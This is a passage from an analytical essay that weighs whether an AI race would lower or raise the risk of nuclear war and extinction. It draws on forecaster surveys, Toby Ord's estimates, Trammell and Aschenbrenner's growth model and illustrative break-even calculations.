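The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for extinction is close to the superforecasters'. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance that nuclear war and the resulting famine would end humanity within a century at 1 in 1,000, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes his warning that his figures are not precise and show only the right order of magnitude. According to a summary of his 2024 update, *The Precipice revisited*, the risk of nuclear war has risen since the book because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

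Other estimates of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome over roughly the next century range from 0.005 to about 1.6 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) doesn't count nuclear war as an existential risk. In October 2026 a Lancet commission called the risk of extinction from nuclear war this century "non-zero". But *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission's figures came from the 2022 tournament, so they aren't new evidence.

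### Why the choice of outcome matters

The break-even formula is the same for a border clash and for extinction, but the benefit of a shorter wait is very different. Suppose a race cuts the wait from 20 years to 10 without adding danger, and AI ends the danger when it arrives. On the experts' figures, the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The chance of extinction by nuclear war falls from 0.14 to 0.07 per cent on the experts' figures, or from about 0.02 to 0.01 per cent on the superforecasters'.

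Even in this favourable case, ten fewer years of nuclear danger would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For someone who cares mainly about extinction, a small increase in another extinction risk, such as misaligned AI, could outweigh that benefit. Someone who also cares about smaller wars has more to gain, but only if AI would prevent those wars too.

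The values of k and r may also differ between outcomes. An AI race might multiply the chance of limited fighting by five, through sabotage and strikes on data centres, but the chance of nuclear catastrophe by only 1.5. A race that halved the wait would then fail the test for war in general but pass it for mass death.

Delaney's estimates, combined with an invented chance of escalation, put the added war risk from sabotage at 1.7 percentage points. If every such war killed more than 10 million people with nuclear weapons, a race would have to shorten the wait by about seven years to offset that added risk, based on the experts' figures.

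### How much a race might raise the hazard

Williams and colleagues also asked how participants would change their forecasts if they knew certain events were going to happen. The median expert's estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe would be 1.8 times as high if they knew the United States and China would fight, and 2.3 times as high if they knew China would invade Taiwan. The experts put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25 per cent.

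These answers allow a rough estimate of k. If a race raised the chance of US-China fighting from 10 to 30 per cent, the risk of nuclear catastrophe would rise by about 18 per cent, so k would be about 1.2. If a race raised the chance of an invasion of Taiwan from 25 to 50 per cent, k would be about 1.4. Both values are well below 2, so a race that halved the wait would still lower the total risk if AI then ended the danger. But if advanced AI is five years away and a race shortens the wait by only one year, k must be below 1.25 for the race to lower the total risk, and the Taiwan estimate is above that.

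These estimates could be too high, because the survey's multipliers don't measure cause and effect. Fighting might partly be a sign that relations were already bad. The estimates could also be too low, because a war over which country will dominate the world might be much harder to contain than the clashes the experts had in mind. A quarter of the experts would raise their estimate of the risk at least fivefold if the United States and China fought.

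More reassuringly, the median participant wouldn't change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This fits Fearon's view that deterrence will survive, though the participants answered in or before 2024, when AI was much weaker.

A single severe crisis could add more war risk than years of ordinary tension. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war (Bunn 2026, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*). That is about the total risk from forty years at 1 per cent a year. If his guess was anywhere near right, a race that caused even one more such crisis would add far more risk than it avoided by shortening the wait by ten years.

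### The growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports faster progress because it starts from a different assumption. In the simplest version, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so speed itself adds no danger.

They illustrate this with a world where the current hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for good. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a large gain for someone who values the distant future highly, but the gain depends on the hazard eventually shrinking towards zero.

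In a second version, the hazard also depends on how fast technology advances. Suppose the hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power z. Doubling the speed then halves the time spent at each level but multiplies the hazard by 2 to the power z. Without any change in safety policy, acceleration lowers the total risk if z is below 1, makes no difference if z is 1, and raises it if z is above 1. This matches the exposure formula, in which a race that halves the wait breaks even at k = 2. Such a race with k = 3 would correspond to a z of about 1.6.

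In this version, good policy can make acceleration safer because a government facing more danger has reason to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their equations exaggerate this effect by assuming that one safety measure can protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does protect against many risky experiments at once, but there are fewer such measures in an AI race, and the competition may discourage rivals from spending on safety.

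According to the December 2025 version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases the danger of developing new technology if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The safest speed may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

Suppose, hypothetically, that over a 20-year wait ordinary dangers contribute 0.20 to the cumulative hazard and competition contributes 0.05, for a total of 0.25. Doubling the speed halves the hazard from ordinary dangers to 0.10 and doubles the hazard from competition to 0.10, so the total falls to 0.20. Doubling the speed again changes these amounts to 0.05 and 0.20, which brings the total back to 0.25. The total risk is therefore 22 per cent at the original pace, 18 per cent at twice that pace and 22 per cent at four times that pace. Some acceleration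 lowers the risk in this example, but a race four times as fast is no safer than the original pace.

The most relevant warning for AI in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model comes from a case where safeguards improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. If the danger from technology grows slowly enough, the safeguards stay ahead of it and humanity may survive. With enough acceleration, catastrophe becomes certain. Treaties and trust between armed forces may well be safeguards of this kind.

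*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which transformative AI does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the hazard of extinction. The two models differ largely on whether wealth and technology will eventually make people safer. Neither result is conclusive for ordinary great-power war, because both concern only extinction or something equally final, and a war that killed 100 million people would not count as either.

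### What would happen without acceleration

Supporters of acceleration can object that a slower world would be dangerous too. Power would still shift between states as economies grew and China built more warheads. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reports that, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, nuclear-armed states are taking weapons out of storage and putting them on delivery systems. These dangers raise h in later years. If the hazard is 1 per cent for the first ten years and 2 per cent for the next ten, the break-even point for a race that halves the wait rises from 2 to 3.

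Only the danger in the years that a race would cut from the wait counts in favour of racing, because anything that raises the risk of war before then does so with or without a race. The forecasts also already include some of these dangers, since participants who gave higher numbers often mentioned weaker arms control and growing tension between nuclear powers.

A slower world could also become safer. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that six policies together, including a secure network for crisis communications, would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. In the illustration, halving the hazard over a 20-year wait gives a total risk of 9.5 per cent, the same as for a ten-year race that adds no danger. But the experts gave only a 15 per cent chance that governments would set up the crisis network, and racing states could adopt the same policies.

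Another reply is that the race will happen whatever any one country or company does. If so, the alternative to joining is a race with one fewer participant, and joining may save little time and add little danger. If a state's participation shortened a race from 12 years to 11, it would do more harm than good if it raised the hazard by more than 9 per cent. For a single company the effects may be tiny. Anthropic's delay might add about three days to the wait, and on the experts' figures those days carry about a 1 in 50,000 chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people.

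The race may not be as fixed as this reply assumes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI firms and finds that regulation and ways of making binding commitments can improve the outcome in some circumstances. The model concerns disaster caused by AI, not war, but it suggests that policy can change how hard competitors race.

It also matters who accelerates. A state that pulls far ahead might persuade its rivals that neither racing nor attacking is worthwhile, which would lower k. It might also end great-power rivalry, which would lower r. But a large lead could frighten rivals into attacking before it became decisive. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the lead calms them, making k 1, and a 30 per cent chance that it alarms them, making k 5. Over ten years, with h at 1 per cent, the total risk is 18.5 per cent, slightly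 higher than the risk from waiting 20 years, even though the lead would probably calm rivals.

Even before AI becomes decisive, it may help prevent war, for example by checking compliance with treaties or identifying false alarms. That would lower k during the race. If racing triples the hazard for five years and better tools then cut it to half the no-race level for the next five, the average k is 1.75, and a race that halves the wait lowers the total risk of war during the wait. If the tools help only in the last two of those ten years, the average is 2.5 and the race raises the total risk. Slovic and Lin warn that present AI could speed up escalation, which is a reason to expect the dangerous years to come first, as Cotton-Barratt does. Slower progress would also delay the helpful tools, but it would give governments more time to learn when to trust them.
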